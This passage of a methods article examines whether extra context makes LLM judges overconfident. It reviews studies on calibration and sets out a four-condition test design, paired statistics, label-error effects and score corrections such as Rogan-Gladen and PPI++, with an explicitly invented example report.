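| Text before the problem | Nearly complete reasoning | First half of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 38% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68% | 50% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90% | 58% |
| An unrelated exchange | 78% | 49% |

The reasoning was the same in every row, so the extra text must have caused the differences, but the effect is smaller than it looks. With nearly complete reasoning, the model almost always chose between the top two categories, 80–90% and 90–100%. If these stand for 85% and 95%, the longest Shakespeare passage raised mean confidence by only about 3 points. When asked for a number instead, the model usually answered 98 or 99, and the passage made 99 slightly more common. The researchers didn't compare confidence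 with accuracy. If the model was right on nearly all of these problems, a small rise could have improved its calibration.

The change in behaviour may matter more than the change in stated confidence. When Qwen3 32B continued the nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without extra text and in 46% with the long passage. It also wrote "but" and "wait" less often, which suggests that it did less checking. In the main experiments, which used other models and 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, reasoning became much shorter and accuracy usually fell. Gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, dropped from 78% to 58% on a set of hard science questions, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 90%. Rodionov and colleagues also tested two models with mathematical lemmas in place of Shakespeare and found a similar effect, so the oddity of a play before a mathematics problem was not the only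 cause.

A judge that grades many items in one conversation is in a similar position. By the fiftieth item, its context contains many unrelated answers and verdicts, and it might check its reasoning less and report more confidence than it would in a new conversation.

### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer also has more text to read before it answers, but it wrote all of that text itself. Unlike a hint or a passage, the reasoning contains no outside evidence, though it may let the model work out something that follows from what it already knows. A change in confidence after reasoning is therefore not in itself an error, whereas a change after an empty hint would be.

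Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, concluded that more reasoning makes models overconfident and that search works far better. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess each label, with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 42% without reasoning to 45% with a small budget, fell to 36% at 768 tokens and returned to 42% at the maximum. Its average estimate of the scientists' confidence was 6% too high without reasoning and 21% too high at 384 tokens. Search raised its accuracy to 88%, and raised that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 49% to 89%.

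This is weak evidence about the confidence-accuracy gap, because the model was never asked how sure it was of its own answer. "Overconfidence" here means overestimating how sure the scientists were. More reasoning also didn't consistently reduce accuracy, which recovered at the largest budgets. The comparison with search is flawed because the IPCC's published reports print the confidence label in brackets at the end of each statement. A model that searches for the statement can find the label and copy it instead of weighing evidence.

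Web search worked much worse when the answer was harder to look up. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate figures such as the share of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. They chose statistics that did not appear verbatim in published sources and calculated the true values from raw survey data. In a small preliminary test, web search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It seemed to help GPT-5.2, but this could easily be due to chance.

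In their main experiment, Hobor and colleagues asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. More effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but the share that contained the true value did not change significantly. The researchers found no sign that extra reasoning generally made models more or less overconfident. These comparisons are imperfect because the models answered different questions at different effort settings. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, mostly because it used up its tokens before answering.

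Results were more favourable in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models trained to reason at length with versions of the same models without that training, or with reasoning switched off. All had about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.04, against 0.13 for the ordinary version, with almost the same accuracy (73% and 72%). The count of 33 may be too high, because the published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the last digit on all six question sets, which looks like a copying error.

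The better evidence comes from following a single model as it reasons. Yoon and colleagues interrupted models at ten equal steps in their reasoning and asked each time for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, accuracy stayed fairly stable, but the reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as they went on. Their own text narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, with no new information from outside. Ordinary models that explained their answers step by step showed no such improvement.

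Calibration depended more on the content of the reasoning than on its length. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to remove alternatives and backtracking from the Qwen2.5-based model's reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning (0.15). Adding the word "wait" to make the models continue after they had finished did not reliably improve calibration. This fits Hobor's experiment, where reasoning effort had no clear effect, since a larger budget doesn't guarantee that a model will use it to question its answer.

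The edited reasoning resembles the explanations that judges usually receive, which argue for one conclusion and leave out the alternatives the writer rejected. If judges respond as this model did, explanations that include those alternatives might leave them better calibrated than one-sided explanations of the same length.

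## How to test whether added context widens the gap

Few of the experiments described so far recorded both accuracy and confidence for the same verdicts, with and without context, and included a placebo. The energy-forecasting study came closest, but its judges gave ratings instead of probabilities. An evaluation team can run a more informative test on its own judge with a few hundred labelled items.

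### Four versions of every item

Suppose a team uses an LLM judge to decide whether a chatbot's answers to physics questions are correct, and wants to know what happens when the judge also sees a worked solution. The judge assesses every answer under four conditions:

- No context: only the question and the chatbot's answer.
- Real context: the worked solution to that question.
- Placebo context: a text of equal length with no information about the right verdict.
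- Misleading context: a plausible solution of equal length that supports the wrong verdict. If the chatbot's answer is wrong, this solution has to reach the same wrong answer.

In every condition, the judge gives a verdict on the same items, along with the probability that each verdict is right. Because the items don't change, differences in difficulty can't explain a change in the results.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
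|---|---|
| Real context against none | The whole effect of adding the context |
| Placebo against none | The effect of extra text without useful information |
| Real context against placebo | The effect of the information, with length held constant |
| Misleading against real context | The effect of the context being wrong |
| No context, run twice | Random variation |

The decision whether to use the context should rest on the comparison of real context with none. The other comparisons help explain the result. If the gap widens as much with the placebo as with the real solution, shortening the context might help. If it widens only with the real solution, the judge is probably giving good information too much weight.

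Misleading context will usually lower accuracy, so the main question is whether confidence falls too. The team should weight the results by how often its context is wrong. If correct solutions widen the gap by 5 points and misleading ones by 40, and 5% of the solutions in use are wrong, the average effect is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 40, or about 7 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test like the repeated run without context. It takes this test from an earlier method that also included positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. Misleading context can serve as a positive control here. If a wrong solution changes neither verdicts nor confidence, the judge is probably ignoring the context, and a small effect from real solutions would be weak evidence of how it handles information.

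### Choosing a placebo

The simplest placebo, used in the energy-forecasting study, is another item's context, which is similar in style and length to the real context. But text from another item can influence a verdict. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model that read solutions to unrelated problems became less accurate, and 104 of its 192 wrong outputs matched an answer to one of those problems. The experiment excluded placebo answers that happened to be correct for the target problem.

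A neutral text, such as a description of how the exam board writes its questions, avoids this problem, provided it contains no possible answers or reassurance about the chatbot's reliability. But its style differs from that of a worked solution, so a team that has the resources should test both the neutral text and the mismatched solution as placebos. If both raise confidence, the added text itself probably explains the increase. If only the mismatched solution does, the judge is probably responding to something in that solution.

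### Keeping everything else the same

Each judgement should have its own conversation, because earlier verdicts can affect later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts pulled new ones in the same direction by about 5 percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty.

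Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found the opposite when judges assessed 30 research proposals in one batch. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 67% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73% of those that followed a rejection. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one. A team therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming its direction.

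Li and Ding show that shuffling the batch and averaging the verdicts is usually enough to find the best item in a pool, but can give the wrong answer when comparing two groups of items, however many verdicts the team collects. This happens because the same influence changes borderline verdicts more than clear ones. In their model, for example, an influence that lowers a 50% chance of acceptance to 27% lowers a 95% chance only to 87%.

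The team should also keep the same wording for the confidence question, the same position for the context in the prompt and the same sampling settings throughout. If the judge compares two answers, each should come first equally often in every condition. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team should run the four conditions in mixed order over the same period.

Human graders remember items, so each person should judge each item only once. With four graders and four groups of 100 items, each grader can judge a different group in each condition, so that every item still appears in every condition.

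The ground truth must be independent of the context under test. If the team counts a verdict as right when it matches the worked solution, a judge that copies the solution will look accurate even where the solution is wrong. Experts should label the answers before the test, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The same labels should apply in all four conditions. Several people should label each item, because some judgements are contestable. When Temkit asked five people to sort 63 items into clearly good, borderline and clearly bad, all five agreed on only 41% of the items.

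### A worked example with 400 items

Suppose the team tests 400 answers. The worked solutions correct 36 of the judge's verdicts (9%) and spoil 24 (6%).

| | No context | Real context | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 73% | +3 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 88% | +8 | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| Gap (points) | 10 | 15 | +5 | 1.0 to 9.0 |

To get the interval for the gap, the team computes one number for each item:

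d = (change in confidence) − (change in correctness)

Correctness is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the judge's confidence rises from 80% to 90% and its verdict stays the same, d is 10 points. If the verdict instead changes from wrong to right, d is 10 − 100 = −90 points. The effect of context on the gap is the average of d over all items, here 5 points.

The uncertainty depends on how much d varies. The change in correctness is +1 for 9% of items, −1 for 6% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09 + 0.06 − 0.03² = 0.149. Suppose the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 12 points (variance 0.12² = 0.014) and is unrelated to the change in correctness. The variance of d is then the sum of the two, 0.163, and its standard deviation is 40.4 points. The standard error is 40.4 / √400 = 2.02 points, and the 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.02, or about 1 to 9 points.

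With real data, the team can compute the standard deviation of d directly, without assuming that the two changes are unrelated. If confidence rises most where the context corrects a verdict, the interval will be narrower than under that assumption.

With 100 items and the same percentages, the interval would be −3 to 13 points, which includes zero. About 510 items would give an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. More precise measurements of confidence would hardly help, because over 90% of the variance comes from the changed verdicts.

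Using the same items in both conditions makes the test much more precise. The standard error of the change in accuracy is 1.9 points here, but would be 3.2 if each condition had its own 400 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the same items when comparing models.

### Why two separate significance tests are not enough

In the smaller test with 100 items, the interval for the rise in confidence would be 5.6 to 10.4 points, which is clearly significant. The interval for the rise in accuracy would be −4.6 to 10.6 points, which is not. These results would not be enough to conclude that context raised only confidence, because accuracy may have risen by 8 points too, and the interval for the difference between the two changes includes zero.

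A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example. Two experiments estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the larger effect is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance.

This mistake is common in medicine, where researchers test each treatment group against its own starting point. According to *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, they can then find a difference between two equally effective treatments up to 50% of the time.

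The risk can be even higher for calibration, because confidence usually varies less than correctness. Suppose context truly raises confidence and accuracy by 3 points each, leaving the gap unchanged. With 400 items and the same variation as above, the rise in confidence would be significant almost every time, and the rise in accuracy only about a third of the time. A team that ran two separate tests, rather than testing d as it should, would wrongly report growing overconfidence in about two out of three experiments.

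A non-significant d doesn't show that context is harmless. To show that it is, the team should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, such as those within 3 points of zero, and check that the whole interval lies in that range. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the statistics of LLM graders from the UK AI Security Institute, calls this range a region of practical equivalence. The test above would need about 700 items for its interval to fit within 3 points of zero, even if the estimated effect were exactly zero.

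The four conditions also allow six pairwise comparisons, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. In a simulation of four equally good models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The team should name its main comparison beforehand and use a stricter significance threshold for the others.

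### How label errors exaggerate the effect

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the verdicts and the context. A right verdict then counts as right 90% of the time, and a wrong verdict counts as right 10% of the time, because the label is wrong too. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8 × a

Any measured change in accuracy therefore shrinks by a fifth. In the example, the true accuracies of 70% and 73% would appear as 66% and 68.4%, a gain of 2.4 points instead of 3. Label errors don't affect confidence, which still rises by 8 points, so the gap appears to widen by 5.6 points instead of 5.

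The bias is larger when the context is more useful. If context raises an evaluator's confidence and accuracy from 60% to 80%, the true gap between them doesn't change. But with 10% of the labels wrong, measured accuracy would rise from 58% to 74%, and the measured gap would widen by 4 points. Collecting more items wouldn't help, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value. If context lowers accuracy, the same errors make the drop look smaller.

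Label errors related to the context can have the opposite effect. If labellers relied on the same faulty worked solutions that the judge sees, context would seem to raise accuracy more than it does, which would hide a widening gap.

The team can estimate the label error rate by having experts recheck a random sample. Rechecking only the items where the judge disagreed with the label would favour the judge, because label errors that match the judge's wrong verdicts would go uncorrected.

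### Repeated judgements and mixed-effects models

If three judges each assess 400 items five times in each of four conditions, they produce 24,000 judgements of only 400 items. Judgements of the same item tend to resemble one another, so treating all 24,000 as independent would make the intervals far too narrow. Temkit estimates that his 8,387 scores from 63 items held about as much information as 870 independent scores.

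A mixed-effects model accounts for this. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) describes it as a regression that estimates an average trend while adjusting for differences between groups of data points, which here are the items. For this test, the quantity to model is g, confidence minus correctness. A verdict with 80% confidence has a g of −0.2 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, and the average of g is the gap. The model is

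g = baseline + condition effect + judge effect + item effect + noise

The item effect gives each item its own starting level, because a judge will be more overconfident on some items than on others. The condition effect for real context is the average shift from the no-context condition, which equals the average of d.

Modelling accuracy and confidence separately, as Lukassen and colleagues did, shows whether each changed. But their accuracy model estimates the odds of being right and their confidence model the odds of giving a higher confidence rating, so subtracting one effect from the other would be meaningless.

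Leaving out the item effect loses the precision gained by using the same items throughout. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions and at first adjusted only for each question's subject. The standard error of a difference between two models was then 1.57 points, about what it would be if the two had answered different questions. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired comparison.

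Context may help with some items and hurt with others. With several runs per item, the statistical model needs a term, often called a random slope, that lets the condition effect vary between items. Without it, the model treats repeated runs of the same item as independent evidence about the average effect. Models with this term sometimes can't be fitted reliably, which is why *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* dropped it from the analysis of language models. A simpler solution is to average d over the judges and runs for each item, then compute the interval from the 400 averages as in the worked example.

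Items can also come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, ignoring such groups made the standard error of a model's average score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. If the factor were 1.4 in the worked example, the correct interval would be −0.5 to 10.5 points and the result would no longer be significant. The team can allow for groups by adding a group effect to the statistical model, or by repeatedly resampling whole groups and recalculating the average of d.

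### Measurement traps

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show the direction of a change. A judge that is 5 points underconfident on every item without context and 5 points overconfident with it has an ECE of 0.05 both times, although the signed gap between confidence and accuracy has moved by 10 points.

Measured ECE is also too high in small samples, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy can only add to it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives 100 verdicts, spread evenly over confidence levels of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. Its measured ECE would average about 0.07, or about 0.035 with 400 verdicts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that this bias grows as true calibration improves, so if context improves a judge's calibration, measured ECE will understate the improvement. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers an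 estimator that corrects much of the bias, and *V-ECE* (2026) avoids inflating the error by measuring it on held-out data. Any comparison of ECE should at least use the same number of verdicts in each condition.

A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean a verdict has an 80% chance of being right, and the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Dubois and colleagues recommend a model that estimates the spacing from the data, but this doesn't turn ratings into probabilities. A team that has only ratings can use a separate set of items to find how often verdicts with each rating are right without context. If verdicts rated 5 are right 85% of the time without context and 75% of the time with it, the rating has become less trustworthy.

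Confidence can hit a ceiling. A judge that starts at 96% confidence can gain at most 4 points, so any context that raises its accuracy by more than that will narrow the gap, however badly the judge weighs evidence. The practical ceiling may be lower than the top of the scale. In one experiment, Lukassen and colleagues considered their judges at the ceiling when mean confidence was about 4.0 out of 5. A pilot run without context will show whether confidence has room to rise.

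Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. In the city-guessing game, Qwen2.5 72B's sampling confidence rose from 70% to 82% after an informative hint, although its accuracy over the whole game was 16%. Repeated answers vary even less when the verdict is binary, and in Temkit's pilot tests about 96% of them matched the majority. Context can also make runs more alike because they all follow the same text, so if that text contains a wrong solution, every run could reach the same wrong verdict.

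Selecting test items by whether the judge got them right without context gives misleading results. In the worked example, the judge is wrong on 120 items without context, and the worked solutions correct 36 of them. A team that tested only these 120 items would see accuracy rise from 0% to 30%, since none of the verdicts could get worse. If it tested only the 280 items that the judge had got right, accuracy would fall from 100% to 91%. Even if the context had no effect, random variation between runs would produce smaller changes in the same directions. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) advises choosing subgroups in advance or with separate data. For example, the team could use another judge's errors to decide which items are hard.

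Replies without a usable verdict can also distort the result, especially if they are more common in one condition. About 7% of the replies in Temkit's experiment were unusable. His average effect shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025 under the least favourable assumption about the missing verdicts. The team should count unusable replies in each condition and check whether its conclusion holds under both the most and least favourable assumptions.

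### When discrimination matters more than the average gap

The average gap matters most when people take the judge's confidence at face value. If the team instead sends a fixed share of the least confident verdicts to a person, it needs to know how context affects discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

Suppose a person can check 100 of the 400 verdicts. Without context, the judge makes 120 errors, and 60 of them are among its 100 least confident verdicts, so 60 errors remain after the check. With context, the judge makes 108 errors, but its confidence is so uniform that checking the 100 least confident verdicts is no better than checking 100 at random. The person finds about 27 errors, and about 81 remain. More errors therefore remain with context, even though the judge is more accurate. Scaling down the judge's confidence would close the average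 gap but leave those 81 errors.

Discrimination can be worse than chance. In the energy experiment with corrupted inputs, AUROC was about 0.28 without explanations and 0.32 with them, so the judges were usually more confident when they were wrong. Sending their least confident verdicts to a person for review would have caught fewer errors than sending verdicts chosen at random.

The team should calculate AUROC separately for each condition. If it pools verdicts made with real context and verdicts made with misleading context, confidence may seem to identify errors only because both confidence and accuracy are higher with real context. Confidence could still be useless for deciding which verdicts to check within each condition.

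## What to report about context and confidence

Published evaluations rarely let a reader work out how context affected the grader. Many scores come from an LLM judge, and as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, it has become common practice to report the judge's raw verdicts without correcting for its errors or giving a confidence interval. To tell whether context made a grader overconfident, a reader needs:

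- What the evaluator saw: the full prompt, the source and length of the context, whether software shortened it, and how often it was wrong or missing.
- Accuracy, mean confidence and the gap between them under each context, measured on the same items.
- How many verdicts the context corrected and how many it spoiled.
- How the team obtained the confidence figures, including the exact wording of the question or the number of repeated runs.

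Corrected and spoiled verdicts need separate counts because they cancel out in any net figure. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar cancellation between false positives and false negatives. An LLM judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

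### A model report

Suppose a team has an LLM judge check 500 chatbot answers about household appliances, 300 of which are correct. The team's report could include the following paragraph and table. All details and numbers are invented.

> The judge received the customer's question and the chatbot's answer. In one condition it also received the right page of a manual, placed before the question, and in another it received a page about a different appliance instead. Each judgement took place in a separate conversation. After its verdict, the judge gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the verdict was right. Two engineers labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. In normal use, the search system retrieves a wrong page for about 4% of questions.

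| Invented results | No page | Right page | Wrong page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% | 66% |
| Mean confidence | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| Gap (points) | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| Change in gap (95% interval) | – | −4 (−7.9 to −0.1) | +10 (6.1 to 13.9) |
| Verdicts corrected / spoiled | – | 75 / 20 | 30 / 60 |
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60% | 80% | 75% |

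The right page raised the judge's confidence but raised its accuracy more, so the gap between them narrowed. The wrong page raised confidence but lowered accuracy, widening the gap. With a wrong page 4% of the time, the gap changes by an average of 0.96 × (−4) + 0.04 × 10, or about −3.4 points, so the team should keep the manual. Readers whose search systems fail more often can redo the sum with their own failure rate. At 29% or more, the manual would no longer narrow the gap.

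This format is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helps readers make better decisions. A team that has already run the four-condition test can use it with little extra work, since every figure comes from the same data.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

In the invented example, 60% of the chatbot's answers are correct. The judge would pass 64% of them with no page, 59% with the right page and 46% with the wrong one. The chatbot's score therefore depends on what the judge saw, even though the answers are the same.

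*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, corrects such scores with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it fails. The procedure has four steps:

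1. People label a sample of answers as correct or incorrect. This is the calibration set.
2. The judge assesses the same sample, which gives estimates of its sensitivity and specificity.
3. The judge assesses the full test set, which gives a raw pass rate.
4. The team computes

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a raw rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the corrected rate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. If 833 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes about 750 of those and about 50 of the 167 incorrect ones. That makes 800, which matches the raw rate of 80%.

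The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But the same judge would report 48% for a chatbot that is right only 30% of the time. Two chatbots with true rates of 30% and 83% would therefore appear 32 points apart instead of 53.

The corrected rate is less precise than the raw one. Suppose the 80% comes from 1,000 answers, and the calibration set contains 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. The 95% interval is about ±2.5 points for the raw rate and about ±9.5 for the corrected rate, mostly because sensitivity is estimated from only 100 answers. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the calibration set would contain about 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers, which would narrow the corrected rate's interval to ±8.7 points.

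In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, their method's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

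People could also label a random sample of the test answers instead of using the judge. In the example, 200 such labels would give an interval of about ±5 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%, even when it can assess unlimited answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

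Very small calibration sets can produce impossible corrected rates. When the catalogue audit applied the same formula to MovieLens, a film dataset, it estimated specificity from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction changes the score but not the judge's stated confidence. The same error rates can be used to work out how confident the judge should be. In the example, 750 of the 800 answers it passed were correct, so it should be 94% confident in a pass. Of the 200 it failed, 117 were incorrect, so it should be only 58% confident in a fail. For the chatbot that is right 30% of the time, these figures are 56% for a pass and 94% for a fail. A judge can therefore be calibrated on one chatbot and badly overconfident on another without changing, so a report should give the share of correct answers alongside the gap.

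### Why new context needs new error rates

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set and the test set. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompting for both. Adding context changes the prompt, so the old error rates may no longer apply.

In the invented appliance report, the raw pass rate with the right manual page is 59%. The formula gives the true rate, 60%, if it uses the error rates for that condition, but 47.5% if it uses the error rates measured without a page. In the second case, an improvement in the judge would make the chatbot appear to have become much worse.

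Real changes can be larger. Adding a reference summary to the article more than doubled Gemini's false alarms on news summaries. If 80% of the sentences in new summaries were correct, Gemini would pass about 25% of all the sentences when it saw both texts. Correcting that figure with Gemini's error rates from seeing only the article gives 18%, which is further from the true 80%.

When a judge's context changes, a team can measure the new error rates without new human labels by rerunning the judge on answers that are already labelled. The labels describe the answers, so they stay valid whatever context the judge is given. Rerunning the judge takes little effort, so teams have little excuse for skipping it.

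Sometimes only part of the test set has context, for example because a search finds nothing for some items. When other factors such as answer length affect a judge's errors, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for each group, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. The same procedure should work for items with and without retrieved text, provided each group has enough labels.

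### One calibration set for several models

Reusing one estimate of a judge's sensitivity and specificity for every model can make the less accurate model look better, even though both rates describe the judge. Fiedler tested this reuse by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but most of the estimates favored Qwen2.5.

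| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points (95% interval) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected, shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate calibration sets | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

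Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. A 3-point mistake in the numerator becomes 5 points when J is 0.6 and 30 points when J is 0.1. In biology, J was 0.38 for Mistral's verdicts on Qwen2.5 and only 0.09 for its verdicts on Gemma 3. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3, so a Gemma judge's familiarity with its own model family can't be the whole explanation.

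PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. It got the direction right but estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. This would have clearly revealed the error from shared calibration in biology, but not in mathematics. On the mathematics questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. Yet shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

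Lee and colleagues prefer the 1978 formula and Fiedler prefers PPI++, largely because they worry about different problems. The formula still works if the calibration set and the test set have different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ doesn't need the judge's error rates to be the same across models, but its labelled answers must be typical of the model under test. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise. A team that labels a random sample of each model's answers should therefore probably use PPI++. A team with an old calibration set and a new test set has more reason to use the formula, but it should first check some of the new model's answers.

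Fiedler varied the model under test and kept the judge's context fixed. The same arithmetic applies when context changes the judge's error rates, so comparing two models is unreliable if the judge had reference answers for only one of them.

### Ranges for ratings

Many judges give a rating instead of a pass or fail. Conformal prediction turns such a rating into a range that should contain the human rating a chosen share of the time. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine versions of the method. The simplest form works as follows for a 90% range:

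1. People and the judge both rate n items, say 99.
2. For each item, the team computes the absolute difference between the two ratings.
3. It sorts the differences and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), here the 90th. Suppose it is 1.2.
4. For a new item, the range is the judge's rating plus or minus 1.2. A rating of 3.5 gives 2.3 to 4.7.

If people give only whole-number ratings, the range can shrink to 3 to 4, because those are the only possible ratings within it. The method needs no assumption about how accurately the judge estimates its own reliability, since the range's width is calculated entirely from the judge's past errors.

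A range that contains the human rating as often as it should can be too wide to be useful. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a standard version of the method, Sheng and colleagues found an average width of 1.15 points for the consistency of summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.87 for coherence and 3.82, almost the whole scale, for answers to DROP, a set of reading questions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B needed ranges of about three of the five possible ratings to reach the 90% target for coherence. Some versions gave narrower ranges but missed the target. One covered only 69% to 79% of the human ratings on four reasoning sets, each with about 100 items for calibration.

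The guarantee also holds only on average. Ranges that cover 97.5% of easy items and 60% of hard ones meet a 90% target if four fifths of the items are easy.

The average width of the ranges is useful to report alongside the judge's stated confidence. A persuasive but useless explanation may raise a judge's stated confidence, but it can't narrow ranges that the team has fitted to the judge's errors with that explanation present. If context narrows the ranges while coverage stays at 90%, the judge's ratings have become more informative.

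The ranges must come from items with the same kind of context, because the method requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration items and new items together would make no statistical difference. A second ICML 2026 paper, *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh et al., 2026), proposes a way to relax this requirement. Earlier methods gave more weight to calibration items that resembled the new ones, but resemblance is hard to measure in long texts, which differ in many irrelevant ways. Noh and colleagues first reduce each input to a few features that explain the judge's errors, then compute the weights from those. They report coverage closer to the target than other methods achieve when the model, its way of generating responses, or the topic changes. *Range-GRPO* (2026) already uses the technique in training, where each update to a model changes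 the responses that the judge scores.

Weighting the calibration items will probably not remove the need to recalibrate for new context. Weighting helps when the calibration set contains some items like the new ones. If the judge never saw a reference answer during calibration, the set has no items with reference answers to weight more heavily.

### Recording a verdict before showing the context

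Evaluators can also record their verdict and confidence before they see the context and again afterwards. The idea comes largely from forensic science. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match years earlier, and told them that the prints came from a notorious false match. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

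In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which the examiner analyses and documents the fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. The examiner can revise that analysis later, but the procedure limits the revisions and requires a record of them. This stops examiners from finding features in a blurred print only because the suspect's print has them. The evidence that context can sway examiners is stronger than the evidence that this procedure makes them more accurate. Neither shows what would happen with graders of AI output.

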